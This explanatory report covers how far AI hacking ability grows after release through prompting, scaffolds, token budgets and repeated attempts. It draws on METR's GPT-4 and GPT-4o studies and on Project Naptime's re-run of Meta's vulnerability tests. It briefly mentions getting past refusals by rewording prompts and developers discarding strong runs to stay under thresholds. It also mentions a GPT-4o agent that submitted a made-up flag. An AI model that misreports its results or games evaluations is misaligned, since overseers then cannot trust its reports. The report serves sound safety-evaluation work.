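# How much AI hacking ability grows after release through better prompting, tools and agent software, and what safety margin testers should add

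## What a post-release gain is and how it is measured

A post-release gain is an improvement that outsiders get out of a released AI model without training a new one. They write better instructions, connect the model to better tools, let it run for longer or retrain it lightly, and it then completes tasks that it failed in the first tests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) starts from the practice of measuring dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to help developers decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. If the model later proves far better at hacking than the tests showed, the developer based that decision on an underestimate.

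### How testers measure hacking skill

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. It cannot run commands or connect to a server by itself, so testers put it inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, runs its actions and manages its memory. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. A model can take in only so much text at once, so scaffolds for long tasks also shorten the record as it grows. In the main experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), the model summarises its earlier work once the record passes 130,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). Most of these researchers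 work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models.

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). Testers hide a string of characters in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model passes if it finds the string, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must carry out an intrusion of many steps in a simulated computer network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates in *More compute, more capability* would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and nobody defends the network, so completing the range is weak evidence that a model could do the same to a company with a working security team.

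Testers also cap each attempt, usually with a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares models over time, and has allowed up to 100 million on its ranges. The basic result is a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used a suite of 71 CTFs and gave each model five attempts at every task.

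A success rate means little to someone who does not know the tasks, so AISI also computes a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its staff timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

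### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model can do with more of this work. The post-release gain is the part of the gap that outsiders close after release. When a later team gets a higher score from the same model on the same tasks, the earlier test missed at least that much ability. Nobody observes the whole gap, because a better team might find more.

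There is also no agreed point at which a tester has done enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of effort, but adds that there will always be some way to improve the score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. The size of a gap can therefore be stated only relative to a particular level of effort, and a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it is, in the words of *Frontier Lag* (2026), "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

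METR (2024), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, proposed a way to estimate how well a model would perform with moderate elicitation without doing all of that elicitation. Its guidelines sort failed attempts by how easily they could be fixed. Spurious failures are those that a small, general fix would remove, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions or an agent that submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. METR advises testers to fix these and rerun the task, or to count the attempt as a success. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a hard technical concept, have no obvious fix, and testers leave them in the score after a good-faith effort on practice tasks. METR also allowed for trade-offs, where a fix that helps on some tasks hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. METR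 described these recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the types of failure behave differently in practice.

### How a fixed model can improve

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known techniques into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for further training. Slightly different categories are more useful for hacking tests, because budgets and repeated attempts have become so important.

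Prompting takes the least work. A tester can ask the model to reason step by step or show it a few solved examples, without training it further. Tools and scaffolding take more work. METR's minimum for a fair test is a command line, room for the model to reason before it acts, and a way to handle tasks too long for the model's memory. METR expected developers to have considerably better agents than its own.

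A larger token budget lets an agent explore, notice a mistake and backtrack, which matters most on long tasks. AISI found that in both cyber and software engineering, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent may fail them only because it ran out of tokens.

Fine-tuning, or further training, slightly changes a model's parameters using a modest amount of new data. A model may have an ability that no prompt brings out. To study this, researchers build "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and check how much of it fine-tuning recovers without the password. Fine-tuning can also have a large effect in ordinary development. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the developers of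 OLMoE Instruct raised the model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 between versions while leaving most of the original training unchanged. Outsiders can fine-tune a model only if they have a copy of its parameters or the developer offers a fine-tuning service.

### Repeated attempts

The remaining method is to try again, and here the expected gain follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model solves a particular task in a fraction p of its attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

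1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one success is about 40%.

| Success rate of one attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | nearly 100% |

By the same arithmetic, testers who make only a few attempts can easily miss an ability. A tester who makes five attempts at a task with a 5% success rate will see no successes about 77% of the time.

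The formula holds for one task, but people often misapply it to a benchmark average. An average of 5% could mean that the model solves every task once in twenty tries, in which case ten tries raise the average to 40%. It could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, in which case ten tries change nothing. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) therefore gives each problem its own p and averages the formula's results over all the problems. This average is lower than the result of applying the formula to the mean success rate whenever tasks differ in difficulty, and it is never higher. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts meant to make models produce harmful answers. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number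 of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over problems improved much more slowly because a small fraction of them had tiny success rates.

Another assumption is that attempts are independent. Fresh runs from the same starting point are nearly independent, but attempts within one run are not, because the model can see its failed work and tends to repeat it. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers up to 999 times and stopped a run when three answers in a row were essentially the same. When the software gave no hint about correctness, that rule ended 92% to 100% of the runs on three benchmarks, in mathematics, medicine and software engineering. In a real intrusion, a failed attempt may also crash the service or alert the people who run it, making the next attempt less likely to succeed than the first.

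With a fixed token budget, a tester must also choose between more attempts and longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues estimated what would happen if a tester split the tokens for one long run among ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, the success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On the research-level problems of FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison did not include hacking tasks. Those are more like FrontierMath than Humanity's Last Exam because the agent works with tools over many steps, so restarts that are too short to make progress probably won't help much.

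### New models, refusals and tests with safeguards off

When a newer model beats an older one, the difference comes from progress in training and is not evidence of what testers missed in the older one. This distinction is less clear when a developer updates a model under the same name. AISI tested two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and the newer version became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. Anthropic had supplied a different set of parameters, so this was a new-model gain. Light fine-tuning by an outsider also changes parameters, but by convention it counts as elicitation because outsiders can do it cheaply to a model they already have.

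Refusals can make a model look less skilled than it is. Developers train most public models to decline requests that look like criminal hacking, and some add filters that block them. If a model refuses half the tasks in a test and a user later finds a wording that gets round the refusals, the score jumps, although the model could already do the tasks. Memorised solutions, cheating and a changed set of tasks can also raise a score without any gain in skill.

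Official testers often run cyber tests with safeguards off so that refusals don't affect the results. The developer gives them a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and disables the filters. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online post on good testing practice, recommends giving outside evaluators at least this much access. METR similarly classes ethical refusals as spurious failures, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them.

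Testing with safeguards off ensures that refusals did not lower the score, so nobody can raise it later just by talking the model out of refusing. The elicitation gap remains, because a helpful-only model still underperforms with a poor scaffold and a small budget. The score also doesn't show what an ordinary user can get from the public version, which depends on how well the safeguards hold. AISI reports that safeguard strength varies between models and that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The safeguards-off score seems more prudent for planning against a determined attacker.

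### The units, and when each misleads

Researchers report gains in several units, and the choice of unit can make the same result look large or small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 percentage points or a ratio of 6. A model that goes from 70% to 95% also gains 25 points, but the ratio is only 1.36. Points understate gains near the top of the scale, where a model at 90% can gain at most ten. Ratios exaggerate gains near the bottom and are undefined when the first score is zero. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions added 14.2 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench and 14.4 on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, but the ratios were 1.40 and 1.27 because the starting scores differed. Reporting both the starting and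 final scores avoids most of this problem.

Measuring a gain as a multiple of time horizon avoids the 100% ceiling on success rates, at least until the model's horizon exceeds the length of the available tasks. AISI estimates that, at the current frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raises the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven. According to AISI's May 2026 description of the suite, the longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. The 14-hour estimate therefore depends on very few tasks and a fitted curve.

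Such a multiple can be converted into months of progress by multiplying the doubling time by the multiple's base-2 logarithm. The result is sensitive to the doubling time, which AISI estimated at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. A sevenfold gain equals about 22 months at the older rate and 13 at the newer one. AISI also found that the recent trend is some 60% steeper when it measures horizons at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. As a rough calculation, applying that to the 4.7-month figure shrinks the same gain to about 8 months.

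The compute-equivalent gain comes from a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, who wanted a common measure for improvements on unrelated benchmarks. To calculate it, testers measure a model's score with the enhancement, estimate how much training compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score, and divide that estimate by the compute used to train the first model. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each mathematical word problem, and a second, fine-tuned model picked the most promising. This pair beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 26. Fine-tuning the second model took about 0.05% as much computing as the original training.

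Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary by Epoch AI, which took part in the review, gives the range as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training, excluding human labour and the cost of running the model, which rose about 200-fold per question in the word-problem case. Davidson and colleagues concluded that a measured score is a lower bound and that developers might add a safety buffer to it.

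The review's evidence has weak spots, several of which it acknowledges. It ran no experiments and took scores from other researchers' papers, and those researchers had reason to choose benchmarks that favored their methods. None of the gains it calculated came from a hacking benchmark. Its unit also gives enormous values where extra training compute hardly helps. One estimate for mathematics was 1.2 million, and the review calls some of these figures implausible. The problem is worse for hacking, because a bare language model cannot run commands. No amount of extra training compute would bring it level with the same model inside a scaffold, so the ratio has no meaning. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a later attempt to build forecasts on the review, ran into the same difficulty and called for experiments on benchmarks of dangerous abilities instead of more estimates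 in this unit.

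## METR's experiments on GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024

In March 2024, the year after the review by Davidson and colleagues, METR published an experiment in which it built a series of agents on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran them on the same tasks. It wanted a rough figure for the safety margin that an evaluator should add to a score. The margin has to cover improvements the developer makes before the next round of tests, and improvements by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the model's weights.

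### The agents

METR used three versions of GPT-4. The raw version had only been pretrained, which means it had learned to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. The March 2023 release and the June 2023 update had also gone through OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model, so a higher score could have come from the base model instead of the post-training.

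METR also wrote four increasingly complex scaffolds, which roughly retraced its development work over the previous year. The basic scaffold had a short prompt explaining the agent's situation and two tools, one for running Bash commands and one for running Python code. The chat scaffold used OpenAI's chat message format and its built-in syntax for calling tools. The third, "all tools", added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and reading images, along with better prompts and fewer ways for the agent to break.

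The fourth scaffold used more computing on each step. The model proposed eight next actions, a reward model rated them, and the agent carried out the highest-rated one. METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the model that proposed the actions on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The method differs from making eight attempts at a task, because the agent still submits only one answer and isn't told whether it is right. It helps only as far as the reward model can identify good actions before their outcomes are known.

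METR combined these parts into six GPT-4 agents. The first three ran the raw model, the March version and the June version on the basic scaffold, so any difference among them came from OpenAI's post-training. The raw model also needed an adjusted prompt that demonstrated how an agent behaves. The other three ran the June version on the remaining, more advanced scaffolds, so any further gain came from METR's work. METR built four more agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, to compare these gains with the improvement from a full model generation.

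### The tasks

The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families, some written by METR and others drawn from public benchmarks. METR picked tasks that it expected to be neither trivial nor hopelessly hard for agents of the time. It had not used any of them to develop its own agents and believed that none were in the models' pretraining data. It ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, which also tripled the weight of those families in the average.

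| Category | Tasks | Share of the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering and reasoning | 151 | 61% | difficult science questions, rough numerical estimates, finding the best input to an unknown function |
| Coding and computer systems | 41 | 36% | repairing a faulty server, building a small web service, copying a simple online game |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 2% | two "Very Easy" exercises from the hacking-practice site HackTheBox |
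| AI research and development | 1 | 1% | a simple experiment in training an image classifier |

Two of the 195 tasks were hacking tasks, and METR chose ones that an agent could do without connecting to a remote machine. Going from failing both to solving both would have raised an agent's overall score by only about 2.4 points. The experiment is therefore evidence about agents' general abilities, and applying its results to hacking assumes that elicitation affects hacking skill in the same way.

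That assumption is doubtful. Answering a hard science question depends largely on what the model knows, so a better way of running commands adds little. Hacking depends much more on running programs, reading their output and trying again, so better tools probably help more with hacking than they did with METR's mix of tasks.

### What the agents scored

METR gave every agent 500,000 tokens per task, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. The agents did not know their budget, so METR could work out afterwards what they would have scored with a smaller budget. Their success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results much for these models.

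In the basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June version on 30±6%. The most elaborate agent, with all the tools and the reward model, reached 38±6%. The error margins are 95% intervals that METR computed by repeatedly resampling its list of tasks and recalculating the score.

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points by METR's count (the rounded scores differ by 25), about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent. METR's own work added another 8 points. That gain took "nontrivial effort" and was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

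The 26-point gain is roughly what an evaluator would miss by testing a raw model without the developer's post-training. Most post-training normally happens before release, although the June update came after release. The 8-point gain is closer to a post-release gain, because METR worked from outside, through the access that OpenAI sells to customers.

For a safety margin, the uncertainty around the 8-point gain matters as much as the gain itself. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about zero to 16 points. Because the two agents attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might narrow that range. The result still does not rule out a gain considerably larger than 8 points, and a cautious evaluator would not take the lack of statistical significance to mean there was no gain.

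METR also ran two agents that other people had written. One was the August 2023 release of AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent. The other was the LangChain software library's implementation of ReAct, a published method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, although AutoGPT was far more elaborate. The ReAct agent had done very poorly until METR added the basic scaffold's methods for shortening long outputs and stopping commands that run too long, and the comparison uses this improved version.

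METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. A tester who runs a well-known agent once may therefore report a lower score than a few dozen lines of simpler code would produce. The comparison leaves out stronger agents of the period because METR had trouble finding any that suited its tasks. Some published methods let an agent submit several answers and use feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow.

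### Why the gains may be too high or too low

METR gave reasons its figures might be too high or too low. The gain might be overstated because METR selected tasks on which its agents were likely to differ. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent solved something. This removed tasks that no agent could solve, on which the gain would have been zero. METR also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. More prompting work would have raised the raw model's 5% score and shrunk the 26-point gain, although that work would itself have been elicitation.

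METR's results may understate how much GPT-4 could improve after release. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, which accepted examples of good output and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. Someone with the weights could do more. METR also skipped some obvious techniques, such as using recordings of humans doing tasks to fine-tune the model that proposes actions. It thought dangerous abilities might have more room to improve than the abilities its tasks tested, because they are further from the skills OpenAI had already trained for.

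METR also put less effort into its GPT-3.5 Turbo agents, mostly reusing what it had developed for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score may therefore be too low, which would exaggerate the gap between the two models and make the post-training gain look smaller relative to that gap.

On balance, these reasons suggest that a determined team working on hacking would gain more than 8 points. The selection effect would make any gain on these tasks look bigger, but it comes from the way METR built this particular set. The limits on fine-tuning, technique and subject matter all suggest a larger gain. In its notes on the strengths and weaknesses of its resources, METR similarly called it likely that others could improve agents significantly more, especially with access to the weights.

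### The elicitation guidelines

Repeating this work for every new model would take a team months. METR's guidelines, published alongside the study, let testers skip most of it by correcting the score for spurious failures, and METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish in about a month.

Evaluators need practice tasks, which they may study as closely as they like, and separate test tasks, which they use only to measure the result. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's Barnes contrasted this with an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a dataset. METR's tests come with a procedure that requires evaluators to show that spurious failures no longer occur on the practice tasks before they start on the test tasks.

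#### Basic elicitation

The evaluators start by fine-tuning the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses its tools and pursues a goal. Raw GPT-4's low score shows what can happen without this step. METR advises them to compare the model with earlier generations, because a new model that is noticeably worse at these basic skills has probably had too little fine-tuning. They should use whichever version of the model or scaffold scores highest.

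#### Sorting the failures

Next the evaluators run the practice tasks, read the records of failed attempts and work on the most important causes. They must remove or work around every spurious failure. They must also address all other major types of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing as they fix others. This limit keeps the work from continuing indefinitely.

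The scheme depends on telling spurious failures from real ones. METR gave three signs that a failure is spurious and comes from a model's habits: an attentive person with no special expertise can spot and correct the mistake, GPT-4 can learn to recognise it with high accuracy, and it recurs, mostly in one direction. For example, a model that always expects tasks to be easier than they are has a bad habit that a little training could correct. A model that sometimes overestimates difficulty and sometimes underestimates it is judging badly, which METR counts as a real failure.

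METR's list of spurious failures also includes writing instructions for a human instead of doing the task, and not knowing the current date. A failure caused by a missing fact counts as spurious only if adding the same sentence to every task's prompt would help across tasks. If the model needs a hint about one particular task, the failure is real. This matters in hacking because agents often fail for lack of one specific idea, and a tester who supplied that idea and counted the success would be partly measuring their own skill.

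Tradeoffs are harder to classify. An agent corrected for abandoning approaches too quickly may then persist with a hopeless one until it runs out of tokens. A web-browsing tool that cannot read a particular site needs code written for that site, and nobody can write such code for every site in advance.

#### Scoring the test

The evaluators then run the test tasks and read every failure again. If a failure is spurious, they can rerun the task, count it as a success, or correct the mistake and let the agent continue from that point. Real failures stay in the score. METR lets evaluators either treat tradeoffs as spurious and correct them during the test, or make a reasonable attempt to address them on the practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

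Counting a spurious failure as a success is easy, but it assumes that the agent would have finished the task without that mistake. On a long task, the agent may have failed at a later step anyway. The score can therefore be too high, and METR's later test on GPT-4o gives some idea of how much.

The score can also come out too low, sometimes through deliberate manipulation. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold could discard its model's best runs as faulty. METR therefore says evaluators should not use their discretion over reruns to lower the total, and it treats a significantly lower score after exclusions as evidence of gaming. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks is another warning sign, because the team may have tuned the agent too closely to the practice set. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a known model such as GPT-4, or on a password-locked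 model, to see whether it recovers abilities the model is known to have.

#### The closing declaration and the later check

At the end, the evaluators write a report explaining why each imperfect test run fell short. They also sign two declarations: that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they calculated is large enough. An outside reviewer can read the records to confirm that every failure left in the score has an explanation the rules allow.

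In the declaration about easy improvements, evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably bring large gains within a week. METR acknowledged that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that brings such gains, and evaluators do not have to rule that out. An evaluator could therefore sign in good faith and still see outsiders raise the score substantially a month later.

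METR proposes checking evaluators' work afterward. Ideally, another team would try to improve significantly on the evaluators' result, and someone would later compare the model's actual performance with the projection. A series of such checks would show whether evaluators' declarations tend to be accurate, which a single report can't show, even if it is careful.

The scheme was still untested, and METR labelled the collection a "beta", version 0.1. METR noted that the method can miss ability if a fixable weakness never shows up as a recognisable mistake. An agent that is slightly worse than it could be at every step might produce no single error for a reviewer to mark as spurious. Reading the records also takes a lot of work, and testers may be unable to reach a confident conclusion in some cases. After testing OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, METR reported that it "could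 not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

### Sorting GPT-4o's failures

In August 2024 METR tried part of the method on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. The suite had 77 tasks in 30 families, which would take a human from a few minutes to many hours. It had more hacking tasks than the March set, including capture-the-flag exercises, a web application with a flaw to exploit, a program whose password the agent had to recover and a cipher to break. The scaffold was again simple, with tools for Bash, Python and submitting an answer. The agent attempted each task ten times and did about as well as METR's human contractors given 30 minutes per task, though with a large margin of error.

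Trained annotators then went through 152 of the failed runs and identified the most important mistake in each. METR sorted these mistakes with the categories from its guidelines:

| Type of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 78 | 51% |
| Tradeoff | 6 | 4% |
| Real | 68 | 45% |

A second classification described the agent's mistakes. The most common was bad reasoning about what to do next, in 43 runs. Bad plans accounted for 25 runs and early submissions for 18. The agent wrote faulty code in 15 runs and misread the result of its own actions in 12. Some failures were careless. In one capture-the-flag exercise, the agent made a sensible plan for recovering the flag, then submitted a made-up flag without carrying out the plan.

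The 51% depends on human judgement about what would be easy to fix. To test that judgement, METR picked one type of mistake that looked especially easy to fix, in which the agent suddenly jumps to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning does not support. METR gave 20 examples to GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, and it recognised all of them, so a scaffold could plausibly catch such mistakes automatically.

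METR then took 10 runs, from 5 tasks, that seemed to have failed in this way. It returned each run to the point just before the mistake and sampled several possible next actions. It chose the first one without the mistake, let the agent continue, and repeated this whenever the problem came back. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated the same action, or a slight variation of it, until its tokens ran out.

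The experiment confirms that some of these failures were hiding ability, but it gives only a rough idea of how many. Four of the ten runs succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 12% to 74% for the true rate. METR also chose runs from tasks where it knew spurious failures were likely, and the patch addressed the mistake it thought easiest to fix, so other spurious failures may respond less well. Because METR reported no comparison group, it is unclear how many of the ten would have succeeded after an ordinary restart from the same point. METR had noted in the example protocol published with the guidelines (METR, 2024) that results can vary widely between identical runs, so some of the four successes may have been second tries that went better.

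### From failure counts to a corrected score

The counts can be turned into a corrected score with a short calculation. Let s be the measured success rate, f the share of failures that are spurious, and r the share of spurious failures that become successes after a fix. The corrected score is

s + (1 − s) × f × r.

Suppose an evaluator measures a success rate of 40% and finds the same mix of failures as METR found for GPT-4o. Of the 60% of attempts that failed, 51% would be spurious failures, which is about 31% of all attempts. If all of these became successes, the score would rise to about 71%. If only four in ten did, as in the patching experiment, it would rise to about 52%.

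| Measured score (hypothetical) | If every spurious failure becomes a success | If four in ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 28% |
| 40% | 71% | 52% |
| 70% | 85% | 76% |

METR did not publish this calculation, which combines numbers that METR gathered for different purposes. The rate of four in ten is uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 74%, so the corrected score for a measured 40% could be anywhere from 44% to 63%. The top row is the least reliable, because a model that succeeds only 10% of the time is probably facing tasks well beyond its ability, and a larger share of its failures than of GPT-4o's is likely to be real.

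The guidelines' easiest option, counting every spurious failure as a success, would give 71%, while fixing those failures and rerunning the tasks would give something nearer 52%. For a safety test, the higher figure errs on the side of caution, but it could lead to restrictions on a model that does not need them. Rerunning gives a better estimate of what outsiders would achieve, but it takes more work.

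As a rough comparison, the June version of GPT-4 scored 30% in the basic scaffold in the March study, and the formula with four in ten would predict a rise to about 44%. METR's work on the scaffold raised the score to 38%, removing about 11% of the failures rather than the 21% that the formula assumes. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the mismatch is weak evidence, but it suggests that marking a failure as easy to fix takes less work than building an agent that avoids it, at least for a team of METR's size in 2024.

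### How the practice continued

METR continued to review failed runs in later evaluations. In November 2025, it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks. When METR reviewed failed runs of an earlier version of the model, it found some that seemed spurious because the tasks had ambiguous instructions or required something missing from the agent's environment. Excluding the seven problem tasks raised the estimate by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

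METR called this procedure highly biased because it had checked for faults only in tasks the model failed, so a fault that makes a task too easy would go unnoticed. The increase was also small compared with the statistical uncertainty range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the same change raised the estimate for the earlier GPT-5 just as much. Cleaning up the tasks therefore affected the absolute figure more than the comparison between models. In a less exact comparison of scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex did worse than METR's scaffold.

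The report also includes an assurance from OpenAI, similar to the closing declaration of 2024, that it had shared with METR any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR said it had not independently verified this and assumed it was true. A developer is better placed than an outside tester to know what its engineers have got out of a model, but it also has more reason to want a low score.

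## Project Naptime and the re-run of Meta's vulnerability tests

METR's 8-point gain came from improving an agent that already worked. In June 2024 two security researchers at Google reported far larger gains on hacking tests that Meta had published two months earlier. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on one group of tests and from 24% to 76% on another. Later papers on AI testing cite both increases as evidence that the original tests missed some of the models' ability, although part of the second increase came from using a different model and changing the scoring.

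### Meta's tests

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) includes tests to track how well language models can exploit software flaws. Generators produce programs of about 100 lines, each with a deliberate flaw, and an input that triggers the flaw, so every test has a solution. Because the programs are random, a model cannot have memorised the answers from its training data.

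Two groups of tests concern memory safety. In languages such as C, a program that writes more data than it has reserved space for can overwrite adjacent memory. In the "buffer overflow" tests, the model had to supply an input that overwrote a neighbouring variable in this way. It earned half marks for changing the variable and full marks for setting it to a number within the required range. In the "advanced memory corruption" tests, it had to find an input that crashed a program containing a less obvious memory error, and scored one if it succeeded and zero if it failed.

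The model got the program's source code and had to reply with a single string in a fixed format, which made the answers easy to mark automatically. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or check whether its answer worked. Bhatt and colleagues asked each model several times and averaged the scores, so one success in several tries earned only partial credit. Meta's procedure therefore fell well short of METR's minimum for a fair test.

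OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on buffer overflow and 16% on advanced memory corruption. The 24% that people usually quote for advanced memory corruption was the best score in Meta's results and came from another model. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

GPT-4 Turbo's 5% on Meta's buffer overflow test is an average score that includes half marks, though *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes it as the share of flaws the model exploited. When the Google researchers repeated Meta's procedure, every point came from half marks, which a model could earn just by sending an input whose length fell within a particular four-byte range. GPT-4 Turbo may therefore not have completed a single exploit in Meta's original test.

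### What Naptime changed

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The team had been developing a scaffold since mid-2023, which it called Naptime because members hoped to nap while it did their work. Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's procedure was unrealistically hard, because human researchers find flaws by forming, testing and correcting hypotheses.

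Naptime lets the model reason at length and gives it four tools for browsing the source code, running Python scripts for exact calculations, watching the program run in a debugger, and reporting that it has succeeded or given up. When the model reports success, a separate component checks whether its input triggers the flaw. Each attempt can last up to 16 steps. The model makes several attempts from scratch, because the team had found that models rarely explored several hypotheses well within one attempt. A test counts as solved if any attempt passes the check.

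Glazunov and Brand ran GPT-4 Turbo under Meta's procedure and then under Naptime. They also changed how they scored the memory corruption tests. A memory error doesn't always crash a program, so they added a standard tool that stops the program when it detects one. Scores are percentages of full marks.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption | Advanced, with an easy crash removed |
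|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 5% | 16% | |
| Meta's procedure repeated, one attempt | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Meta's procedure, 20 attempts | 20% | | |
| Meta's procedure with better crash detection, one attempt | | 32% | 26% |
| The same, 20 attempts | | 42% | 32% |
| Naptime, one attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 100% | 69% | 51% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

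### Where the gains came from

On the buffer overflow tests, the same model went from 2% to 71% on a single attempt, so most of the gain did not come from repeated attempts. Twenty attempts under Meta's procedure reached only 20%, all of it from answers given half marks, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at about 50%.

Glazunov and Brand did not switch off Naptime's features one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the 69 points came from reasoning, tools or feedback. Exact calculation probably matters a lot, because the model has to get both a length and a number right, and Meta's procedure made it do so without writing out any steps. Prompt wording matters too. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's told the model that it needed to exploit a memory flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 26% to 72%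 with 20 attempts.

The results on the advanced tests are less clear. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 16% to 32% with better crash detection alone, which caught correct answers that Meta's marking had missed. Naptime then added only 4 points on a single attempt, and Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it.

Repeated attempts helped mainly in combination with the tools. Going from one attempt to 20 added 10 points without Naptime and 40 with it. A likely reason is that a model that must answer at once tends to make similar guesses each time, while a model that can investigate may follow a different idea on each attempt. The tests also varied in difficulty. If they had been equally hard, ten attempts at a 36% success rate would have solved nearly all of them, but GPT-4 Turbo reached only 69%.

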